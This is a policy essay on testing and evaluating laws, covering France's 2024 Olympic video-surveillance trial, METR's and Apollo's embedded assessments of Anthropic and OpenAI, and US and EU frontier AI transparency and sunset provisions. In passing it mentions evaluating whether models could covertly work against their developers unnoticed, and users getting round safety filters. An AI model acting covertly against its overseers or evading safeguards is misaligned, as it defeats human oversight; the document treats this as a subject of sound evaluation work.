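- require the agency to estimate the likely costs as well as it can beforehand, and to decide by a stated date what follows from the results.

Lawmakers can also write the test into the statute, as the Dutch parliament did. This removes any question about the agency's own authority, but the constitutional rules on equal treatment still apply.

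### The case for randomising law

Abramowicz and colleagues argue that governments should use random assignment far more often, including for the legal duties of ordinary citizens and firms. They note that previous experiments clustered in welfare, health and criminal justice. Their main argument is that the alternatives are weak. States with different laws usually also differ in other ways, such as income or politics, and researchers have to make many debatable choices to isolate a law's effect. Random assignment makes most of those choices unnecessary, which also makes it harder for a partisan analyst to shape the answer.

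One proposal would make three changes. Agencies would publish a "randomization impact statement" with each new rule, explaining how they had tested it or why they had not. Participation in tests would be compulsory, because relying on volunteers biases the results. Legislatures would also pass self-executing experiments, in which the result itself changes the law. In one version, a successful test moves the law in the direction of the experiment and a failed one moves it in the opposite direction. Legislators on both sides of a sincere disagreement about the facts should be willing to accept such a bet, and a refusal would suggest that they really disagree about something else.

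As an example, they suggest suspending the most disputed parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting, for a random set of companies. Many firms say the Act's requirements cost more than they are worth. Existing studies can't easily separate its effects from those of other changes in financial markets at the time.

The article was too optimistic about legal obstacles. It predicted that judicial review of such experiments would be straightforward for agencies, and suggested that courts should give agencies more latitude for an experiment than for an ordinary rule. Nine years later, the D.C. Circuit instead gave the SEC less latitude for an experiment than for an ordinary rule.

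The main objection to assigning legal rules at random is that the government should treat like cases alike, and a lottery can give one person a heavier duty than another for reasons unrelated to anything either of them did. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized "checkerboard" laws, such as one that would ban abortion only for women born in even years. He argued that a legislature passing such a law must endorse a principle to justify one part of it and reject the same principle to justify the rest.

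Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a single principle, the need for information, justifies how a random test treats both groups. Everyone has the same chance of landing in either group, which is more equal than many existing arrangements, where the outcome depends on wealth or influence. They also see no additional wrong in imposing each rule on half the population if the government could lawfully impose either one on everybody. They accept that a test is justified only while the answer is uncertain, so nobody should run a randomised trial of parachutes, for example.

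They are also sceptical of requiring consent, as medical ethics does. People will usually agree to a test that might remove a duty and refuse one that might add a duty. Requiring consent would therefore let governments test only looser laws, and would favour whatever law is already in force.

The reply works well for the firms in the lottery but less well for anyone they might harm. Diners do not choose to take part in a hygiene experiment, and may not know which restaurants are exempt. This matters most when a test exempts some firms from an existing protection, because their customers then face a risk the law used to protect them from. If a test adds a new duty for some firms, the customers of the others are no worse off than before, and the objection is much weaker as long as officials extend the duty promptly once the test shows it is worthwhile.

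## Who supplies the evidence and who judges it

A test with a good comparison group can still give the wrong answer if the people reporting the results have a stake in them. The hygiene rule's pass rate would differ depending on whether it came from city inspectors, the restaurants or a survey of customers.

### What each supplier can see

Regulated firms know the most and have a stake in the result. A restaurant owner, for example, knows how clean the kitchen is on days when nobody inspects it. Selective reporting is a greater danger than outright lies, because a firm can run ten checks and truthfully report only the three it passed.

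Regulators can make every firm answer the same question in the same way, which makes the answers comparable. But an agency that campaigned for a rule, or employs people to run it, has reason to want it to succeed. Its figures also depend on its own activity. If a city starts sending more restaurant inspectors to districts with a bad reputation, the pass rate will fall even though no kitchen has changed.

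Independent evaluators have less reason to favour a particular result, but they see only what the firm, the regulator or the law allows, and most hope to be invited back. An evaluator with little time and few documents will tend to miss problems, and readers may take a report that found no problems to mean that there were none.

Academic researchers have skills that many agencies lack, and they have reputations to protect. But publishing in a journal can take longer than the trial itself, and journals prefer striking results. A researcher who depends on one company for data may also hesitate to publish findings that would lead the company to cut off access.

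Customers and other affected people notice harm that nobody thought to measure, but they often can't tell what caused it. A diner who falls ill may blame last night's restaurant when the cause was something he ate two days earlier. People who know how to complain are also over-represented in complaint counts.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a firm chose not to report. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and the SEC internal documents, including research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook answered that the leaked documents gave a misleading picture of its research. Leaks can prove that a problem exists but seldom show how common it is. Reviewers also can't count on them, although lawmakers can protect employees who come forward.

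### Four roles

Every evaluation involves producing data, analysing them, reviewing the analysis and deciding what to do. When one body takes on two of these roles, the evaluation loses a check. A body that both produces and analyses the data can leave out data that weaken its case, and one that reviews its own analysis is likely to repeat its mistakes. If the people who make the decision also do the analysis, they may decide first and look for support afterwards.

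The SEC's short-selling pilot came close to fully separating those who supplied the evidence from those who judged it, but the economists who analysed the data worked for the commissioners who voted. In the Tick Size Pilot, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator both supplied data and analysed them.

A city council can't pay for four bodies to judge a hygiene rule. If it can afford only one outsider, that person should review the analysis and have access to the underlying data, so that they can also catch errors that inspectors or analysts made earlier. With only the finished report, they could check little more than its reasoning.

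### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

The French Parliament tried to build an independent evaluation into a law it passed for the 2024 Olympic Games. Article 10 of the law, dated 19 May 2023, allowed police and transport operators to test algorithmic video surveillance until 31 March 2025. The software analyses live camera images and alerts a human operator when it detects an event on a fixed list, such as an abandoned bag or someone entering a closed area. The law limited the trial to large sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk, and did not permit facial recognition. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), attributes the software's appeal to a shortage of staff to watch the cameras. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

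Parliament had poor evidence to start from. A 2023 report by the Assemblée nationale, its lower house, noted that a lack of data made it hard to judge how well ordinary video surveillance works. That same year, according to an Assemblée nationale committee record, deputies heard that the government was required to report to the data protection authority on video surveillance commissions but had not done so since 2013. The bill they were debating abolished this requirement.

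For the new trial, the law required the government to give Parliament an evaluation three months before the expiry date. The deputies Belluco, Regol and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Amendement n° CL201* that the evaluation also be published online by the same deadline, and the committee adopted the change.

#### Who sat on the committee

A decree of October 2023 gave the evaluation to a committee with an independent chair and two groups of members. The 13 seats in the independent group were for four members of Parliament, two data protection experts, two technology experts, four civil liberties specialists and the mayor of a town outside the trial. The ten seats in the other group were for the services with an interest in using the system, including the Paris police, SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP.

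The decree barred members of the steering committee, which coordinated the trial, from the user group. The only exception was the steering committee's chair, a senior interior ministry official, who sat on both.

The users also supplied the figures from each test, commented on them, and discussed the indicators with the committee before it adopted them. Police and transport operators therefore had a part in three of the four roles. The independent members did visit command rooms before, during and after the Games, question the camera operators, and hear two associations that opposed the system. But the Paris police used the software at some Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles, without telling the independent members in time.

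The timing also weakened the evaluation. The evaluators started work in February 2024, and the first test took place on 3 March, at a concert in Paris. But the minister did not formally appoint them until 18 June, and they did not adopt their evaluation protocol until 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. By then the government had chosen the software suppliers and the technical specifications. The report was due before the trial ended, so it could not cover the last tests.

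#### What the committee found

The software's performance depended heavily on what it was looking for:

| Event | Committee's judgement of technical performance |
|---|---|
| Intrusion into a closed area, movement of people and vehicles, crowd density | Generally satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, needs improvement |
| Abandoned objects, firearms | Uneven |
| Outbreaks of fire, people who have fallen to the ground | Very unsatisfactory |

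Few alerts led to an intervention, and the committee called the system's practical value limited but real. The system was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary matches and concerts because so many police were already present. Lawmakers had justified the trial by the Games, which turned out to be a poor place to test it. The committee also saw mostly one product, because Wintics supplied the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, and only the city of Cannes used a competitor.

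The committee had trouble measuring how many incidents the software missed. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts and 40 of them are genuine. If there were 50 incidents, it caught 80% of them, but if there were 400, it caught 10%. Operators can count false alerts by checking each alert, but to count misses they would have to watch the rest of the footage, which the software was meant to save them from doing.

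The public submitted almost no comments, which the committee found puzzling. The committee commissioned an opinion study and concluded that people had not received enough information about the trial. It also concluded that the system, as tested, did not violate civil liberties. It left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent, because the decree had given the committee no threshold or decision rule.

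#### What happened next

Officials did not wait for the committee's report, which is dated January 2025. In September 2024 the Paris police prefect, Laurent Nuñez, whose force was one of the main users, spoke in favour of continuing the trial at a parliamentary committee hearing reviewing the Games (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*). On 1 October the prime minister, Michel Barnier, told deputies he wanted to use the methods tried at the Games more widely. Within weeks of the report, the government proposed prolonging the trial into 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill.

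In Parliament, the report's caution became an argument for more time. A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It cited the users' unanimous approval as one reason to extend the trial. Another Assemblée nationale report also called a verdict premature and gave this as a reason to prolong the trial. That conclusion is reasonable if the longer trial is better designed, but otherwise it allows an experiment to continue because it was poorly evaluated.

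Parliament passed the extension in March 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck it down on 24 April on procedural grounds, because the article had no link, even an indirect one, to the transport bill as first introduced. The judges did not consider whether the software worked. In its 2023 decision on the original law, the Council had said that Parliament would have to draw conclusions from the evaluation, taking the system's effectiveness into account, and that the Council could then examine the system's constitutionality again.

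The government next put the trial into a bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, with an end date of 31 December 2027. An Assemblée nationale paper on the bill treats the surveillance trial as one of the bill's main security questions. Deputies were still debating the bill in January 2026. By then Nuñez, who had headed a service that used the surveillance, was interior minister and so part of the government proposing the law.

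The evaluation had less influence than it deserved. It gave opponents an official list of uses that performed badly and made permanent adoption hard to defend, which may be why the government asked for more time instead. But it did not settle whether to continue the trial, which was interrupted by its expiry date and a procedural rule rather than by the findings on fires and falls.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

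The company that trains a frontier AI model produces almost all the evidence about it. The company runs most of the tests and knows how its staff use the model. Outsiders have mostly become involved at the review stage.

Outside review of a developer's evidence can work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an assessment of the risks of automating AI research by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a February 2026 risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey on the use of models was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that it could provide little evidence about the overall level of risk.

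In the autumn METR went further and did the analysis itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and records of code. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed beforehand, according to METR's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

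METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Using Anthropic's own benchmark index, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

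Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still describe its access, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and identify which conclusions relied on it. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions affected some findings more than others. Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores, though it has known limits because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade and may overstate progress on messier work. METR's conclusion that it saw no significant obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months is much harder to check, and METR said its own view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

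Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

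This is a serious reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from everyone. A government office or a second evaluator could read the full version under a duty of secrecy and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. The blanket right to redact also gave the company a benefit unrelated to security, since readers can't tell whether it removed a passage for being dangerous or for being embarrassing.

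Even so, METR was able to publish an unwelcome result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. An outsider with only public documents could not have made this comparison.

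### Embedded assessors

Anthropic separately agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October 2026 it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the details of model architecture. Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, but it may not disclose the redacted content.

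A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms of Apollo's agreement. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training and publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

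| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (e.g. SecureBio) | Material for a limited review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | Findings without prior approval |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | About as much as internal risk staff | Findings without prior approval, with redactions in set categories |
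| METR's November 2026 assessment | Extensive data on AI research, about 15 interviews | Anything Anthropic did not redact |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

A right of approval matters even if a company seldom uses it. If 30 of every 100 reviews turn out badly for the company and it blocks half of those, the public sees 85 reviews, 15 of them bad. The visible failure rate is then about 18%, when the true rate is 30%. The rules for METR's embedded team avoid this, because Anthropic can shorten a report but can't prevent one.

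Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions. Employees often know what the documents leave out, so this rule excludes much of what a whistleblower would provide.

Critics also object to the limits on assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.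 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

Both schemes give far more access than evaluators usually get. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators typically receive inconsistent access, little verifiable technical information, and only days to work. Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can put questions to a model and read its answers. More thorough tests need white-box access, which lets evaluators inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it.

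Limited access leads evaluators both to overstate dangerous abilities and to miss them, and missing them is more worrying. If a safety filter blocks a harmful request, an evaluator who can't switch off the filter will learn little about what the model could do for someone who gets round it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels of access, from the lowest for minor updates to the highest for models with a large jump in ability.

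Anthropic compares its embedded team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank can't end their stay, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models for its evaluations and research. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need any one company's fees. But few evaluators can raise that much, and donors also have views about AI. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include holding no stake in the company and not depending on it for money or operations, but an evaluator that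 needs a company's permission to do its main work still depends on that company in one important respect.

### Who should evaluate the law

METR and Apollo judge models and companies, but a separate evaluator needs to judge whether a law on frontier AI works. Frazier would give this job to university researchers, for example at the AI law centres of the University of Texas, Vanderbilt and the University of Miami. He thinks a trusted group of evaluators would make people who doubt state AI laws more willing to let states try them.

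University centres would be cheap and outside the government, and they could check one another's work. But law schools do not usually train people to measure the effects of a rule, so the centres would need economists and computer scientists. They would also need a legal right to the data, because companies could otherwise refuse their requests. Frazier works at one of the centres he names, and anyone using his plan would have to ask who funds them. A legislature that wants an independent verdict should not rely on AI companies or campaigners for that funding.

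The economist Michael Greenstone proposed a more official solution in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (2009). He objected that the US government weighs the costs and benefits of most rules only before they take effect, when it knows least about them. He wanted more rules to start as trials, and he wanted an independent body to evaluate regulations so that agencies would no longer be the main judges of their own work.

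A permanent body of this kind would build up methods and staff that a temporary committee can't. The Congressional Budget Office's review of the Medicare innovation center shows the value of an outside analyst. The body would still depend on data from agencies and firms, and legislators could cut its budget after a finding they disliked. For frontier AI, it would also have to compete with developers for a small number of experts.

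### Remedies

Lawmakers can write data duties into the rule itself, listing what firms must record, in what format and from what date. These duties would start before the rest of the rule so that a baseline exists. This would have helped in France, where the committee had to discuss its indicators with the users after tests had begun. The burden on firms is small because they know from the start what to keep. They could still choose how to measure, so the regulator also needs the power to inspect the underlying records.

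Secure access is meant to keep data from leaking. Researchers work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection, using temporary accounts that give them only the files they need, and the system logs what they open. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use such safeguards for outside auditors. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the risk is real, although METR believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either. Secure access lets more people review the analysis, but they still need permission to publish their conclusions.

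Firms usually hire and pay their own auditors and can replace them the next year. The best evidence on paying auditors from a common fund instead comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors paid by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

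The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the common fund's separate effect. Judging a frontier model's risks also takes more skill, and leaves more room for disagreement, than remeasuring smoke from a chimney. But the principle carries over easily. Developers would pay a levy in proportion to their size, and a public body would choose the auditors. With only a few developers, the same auditors would soon return to the same firms, so the public body would have to rotate the auditors.

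Publishing the full analysis lets people other than the appointed reviewers check it. The French committee's report came with its protocol, its list of tests and the objections of the associations that opposed the system, so critics could see that the committee had fixed its indicators after testing began. For frontier AI, publishing everything immediately would give away secrets and might help other developers go faster, as McCandlish argues. A statute could require a full version for a small group of reviewers with security clearance, a public version that marks each redaction and gives the reason, and release of the redacted passages after a fixed number of years. A company that removed embarrassing passages would then know that people would eventually read them.

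## Documentation and explanation duties for frontier AI, and when they expire or come up for review

Laws already passed require frontier developers to produce some of the evidence an evaluator would want, including published documents with required contents, a reason for every redaction and outside audits. The dates here come from *United States*, a guide to the new American rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. In the EU, the AI Act has covered general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, since August 2025. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have proposed several.

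### What developers must document

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, those whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

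Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from its own use of the model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds, so it can lower its risk of a fine by setting lenient ones.

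Some of the documents go only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers must also tell the office within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model that results in death or bodily injury. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell the authorities. The public learns about incidents only through anonymised yearly totals.

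New York's law follows California's closely, but it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois, unlike California, requires an independent auditor to check each year whether the developer has complied.

The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential documents. Companies that supply general-purpose models must do four things:

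- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request;
- tell businesses that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Suppliers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Anyone can read and compare the Californian documents, but in Europe the regulator holds most of the evidence, so an outside evaluator would need its cooperation.

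The federal proposals borrow from the states. The June draft in the U.S. House repeats most of California's list, but a breach could cost much more because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that published its framework a month late could owe about $30 million. The draft also requires large developers to hire a government-licensed auditor, who would send the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a report that the public could not obtain under freedom of information law. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, is more open. It would require developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit or assessment, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

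### What developers must explain

The explanation duties are narrower. In California and Illinois, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the reasons. California also requires a justification for each redaction. Both federal texts contain both duties.

A duty to justify changes doesn't cover a framework's original terms, so a developer that starts with a lenient threshold and never revises it never has to explain why the threshold is right. The duty does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, which matters when competition pushes developers to move faster. It may also discourage improvements, although giving reasons for a stricter rule is not usually difficult.

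European rules ask for more. The AI Act requires the technical documentation to set out the key design choices, with the rationale and the assumptions behind them. The fullest explanation duty is in the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the chapter sends the AI Office a report containing:

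- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead.

The conditions are the most useful part for a later review, because they may have occurred by then. If a company wrote, for example, that its judgement assumes nobody can cheaply remove the model's safeguards, reviewers could check whether somebody has.

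The Code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories publish summaries of their safety reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public sees little of the reasoning in them.

None of the American frontier laws requires a developer to explain how a model reaches its outputs. Under the EU's AI Act, people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with a high-risk system, but the organisation that used the system must provide it, not the company that trained the model. The June draft defines "AI interpretability" as the degree to which humans can understand how a model processes information, but directs the Center only to support voluntary interpretability guidelines. Researchers can't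 yet fully explain how a frontier model works, so a legal duty to do so would encourage developers to give plausible explanations that may be wrong.

### Laws with no end date

SB 53 has no sunset clause. From January 2027, three state bodies must report every year: the Office of Emergency Services on incidents, the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures, and the Department of Technology on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The last of these comes closest to a review clause, but it is more about whom the law covers than whether the documents it requires do any good.

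New York's new office will also publish annual reports. Illinois's yearly audits examine each developer's compliance but don't assess whether the law works, since every developer could pass while the risk stayed the same.

The EU Act has the most complete timetable for review. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how the AI Office is functioning. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole regulation to the European Parliament and the Council and propose amendments if necessary.

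The Act also lets the Commission adjust some technical provisions, including the threshold for systemic risk, without a new law. This power runs for five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on its use nine months before the period ends. The power then continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas an ordinary sunset clause ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it.

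In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the digital omnibus, which mainly postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original start date. The 2029 report can therefore draw on four years of documentation from model developers, including three in which the Commission had power to enforce the rules, but less than two years of evidence on high-risk systems.

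#### The call for performance indicators

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that provides for anything like success criteria. Under Article 56, the AI Office and a board of national representatives "shall aim to ensure" that codes of practice state their objectives and contain measures to achieve them, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". They must also aim to have signatories report results regularly, measured against any such indicators. The AI Office and the board must then monitor whether the codes meet their objectives.

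The words "aim" and "as appropriate" make the indicators legally optional, and the drafters largely left them out. The final Code has commitments and measures, some with deadlines, but no indicators with a baseline and a target. A reviewer can check whether a company sent its report on time, but the Code has no test of whether the report made anyone safer.

Indicators in the Code would have given reviewers a baseline, which is hard to reconstruct later, and companies have been filing documents since August 2025. The case for leaving them out was that regulators had little experience with such reports in 2025, and a poor indicator can mislead a review for years. The AI Office could still add indicators when it revises the Code, because under the Act it is expected to encourage revisions as standards emerge.

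### Laws and bills with an end date

#### Utah

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires businesses to disclose in some situations that a customer is dealing with generative AI. It doesn't regulate frontier developers. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory" where companies can test products under temporary relief from some state rules.

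The legislature set the Act to expire on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect. In 2025 it extended the Act to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure duty. A business now has to disclose its use of AI only if the customer clearly asks, except in certain high-risk conversations, such as those with a licensed professional.

The expiry date may have prompted lawmakers to revisit the Act. But they had less than a year of experience with it and had set no targets, for customers' awareness of AI or anything else. The office reports the laboratory's findings to a legislative committee each year and recommends legislation, which gives lawmakers some evidence for the 2027 vote. The office's own existence depends on that vote, so it has an interest in giving a favourable account.

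The expiry could also affect frontier rules. In 2026 State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Developers would have sent their incident reports to the same Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which expires in July 2027 unless the legislature acts. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. If it passes unchanged, lawmakers will have to extend the office or name another recipient.

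#### The June draft

Three years after enactment, the draft would end the transparency duties, the audits, the ban on state laws about model development, the Center itself and the Commerce Department's power to write rules under the transparency section. Protection for whistleblowers has no end date, but it covers people who report violations of federal AI law, and much of that law would have expired by then. The official summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions that the ban on state laws would expire but not that the developers' duties would.

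The draft sets these deadlines, counted in months from enactment:

- Month 2: the Commerce Department establishes the Center.
- Month 5: the Secretary of Commerce appoints its director, if the Center opened on its deadline.
- Month 6: the Center opens a channel for incident reports.
- Month 12: large developers publish their frameworks and hire licensed auditors for the first time.
- Months 18, 24 and 30: further audits follow.
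- Month 36: the provisions expire.

The director would have about seven months to write rules for auditors and license the first ones, while leaving developers time to hire them. If that went to plan, about four rounds of audits would fit before the expiry. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) lists five companies that the large-developer threshold would cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Four rounds would therefore produce about 20 audits. If Congress needed a year to pass a renewal, members would have to start at month 24 with about ten finished audits, two for each company.

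The reports to Congress are even more poorly timed. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the director's first report would have been due on 1 January 2028, the same day as the companies' first frameworks. The second, due a year later, would have been the only one to cover a full year of frameworks and incident reports before the vote. The third would have been due on the day the duties expired.

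A smaller mismatch is that the draft requires developers to keep the unredacted version of anything they publish for at least five years, in a section that expires after three. Under general federal law, a company remains liable for penalties it incurred under a temporary statute before the statute lapsed. It is less clear that the company would have to keep its records, so an evaluator who started work after the section expired might find some of them missing.

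#### The template pilot

The draft's most explicit experiment would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start a pilot programme for a standard documentation template within 180 days of enactment. The template could include the model's name, release date, training data cutoff, supported languages and terms of service, along with its developer and the developer's place of incorporation. Its modular design would let a hospital supplier and a chatbot company fill in different parts. NIST would have to publish a draft template, accept comments for at least 60 days, and provide "objective performance metrics" for each component.

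A year after starting the pilot, NIST's director would report to two congressional committees on whether it worked and, if it did, include a plan to make it permanent. Congress would have the report about 18 months after enactment, in time for the three-year vote.

The draft does not define effectiveness. NIST could judge the template by how many companies used it, how quickly readers found information or how accurate the documents became, and could choose whichever measure looked best. It would also be judging its own programme. The pilot would still help reviewers of the wider regime, since documents in one format are much easier to compare. It would help more if the template covered risk assessments as well as basic facts.

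#### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors dropped the expiry before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after they released the draft. In the introduced bill, only the emergency orders lapse. The duties on developers and the limit on state law are permanent, though the limit is narrower than in the draft. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the limit's targets.

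The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires reviews instead. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year and, at least every two years, the size thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether there are enough licensed assessors and whether they are independent of the industry. From January 2028, Congress would also receive yearly totals of safety incidents.

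When reviewing the thresholds, the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them, so a review can narrow the law's coverage but not widen it. This makes sense if computing becomes cheaper and ordinary models cross the thresholds, but it works badly if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, which is also plausible.

On 19 November Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the federal bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state laws that protect people more than the bill does would now survive, an arrangement called floor preemption. The full text was not public by 29 November, so it is unclear whether the revision restores an expiry date.

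*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. MONITOR would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of SAFE's measures would start after 18 months, so if its sponsors added a three-year limit counted from enactment, as in the June draft, those measures would apply for only half of the term. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and any not passed by 3 January 2027 will die with the current Congress.

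### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Duties | Expiry | Scheduled review | Preset success criteria | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, reasons for changes | None | Yearly, on definitions, from January 2027 | None | Office of Emergency Services, Department of Technology, attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | None | Annual reports by the new office | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
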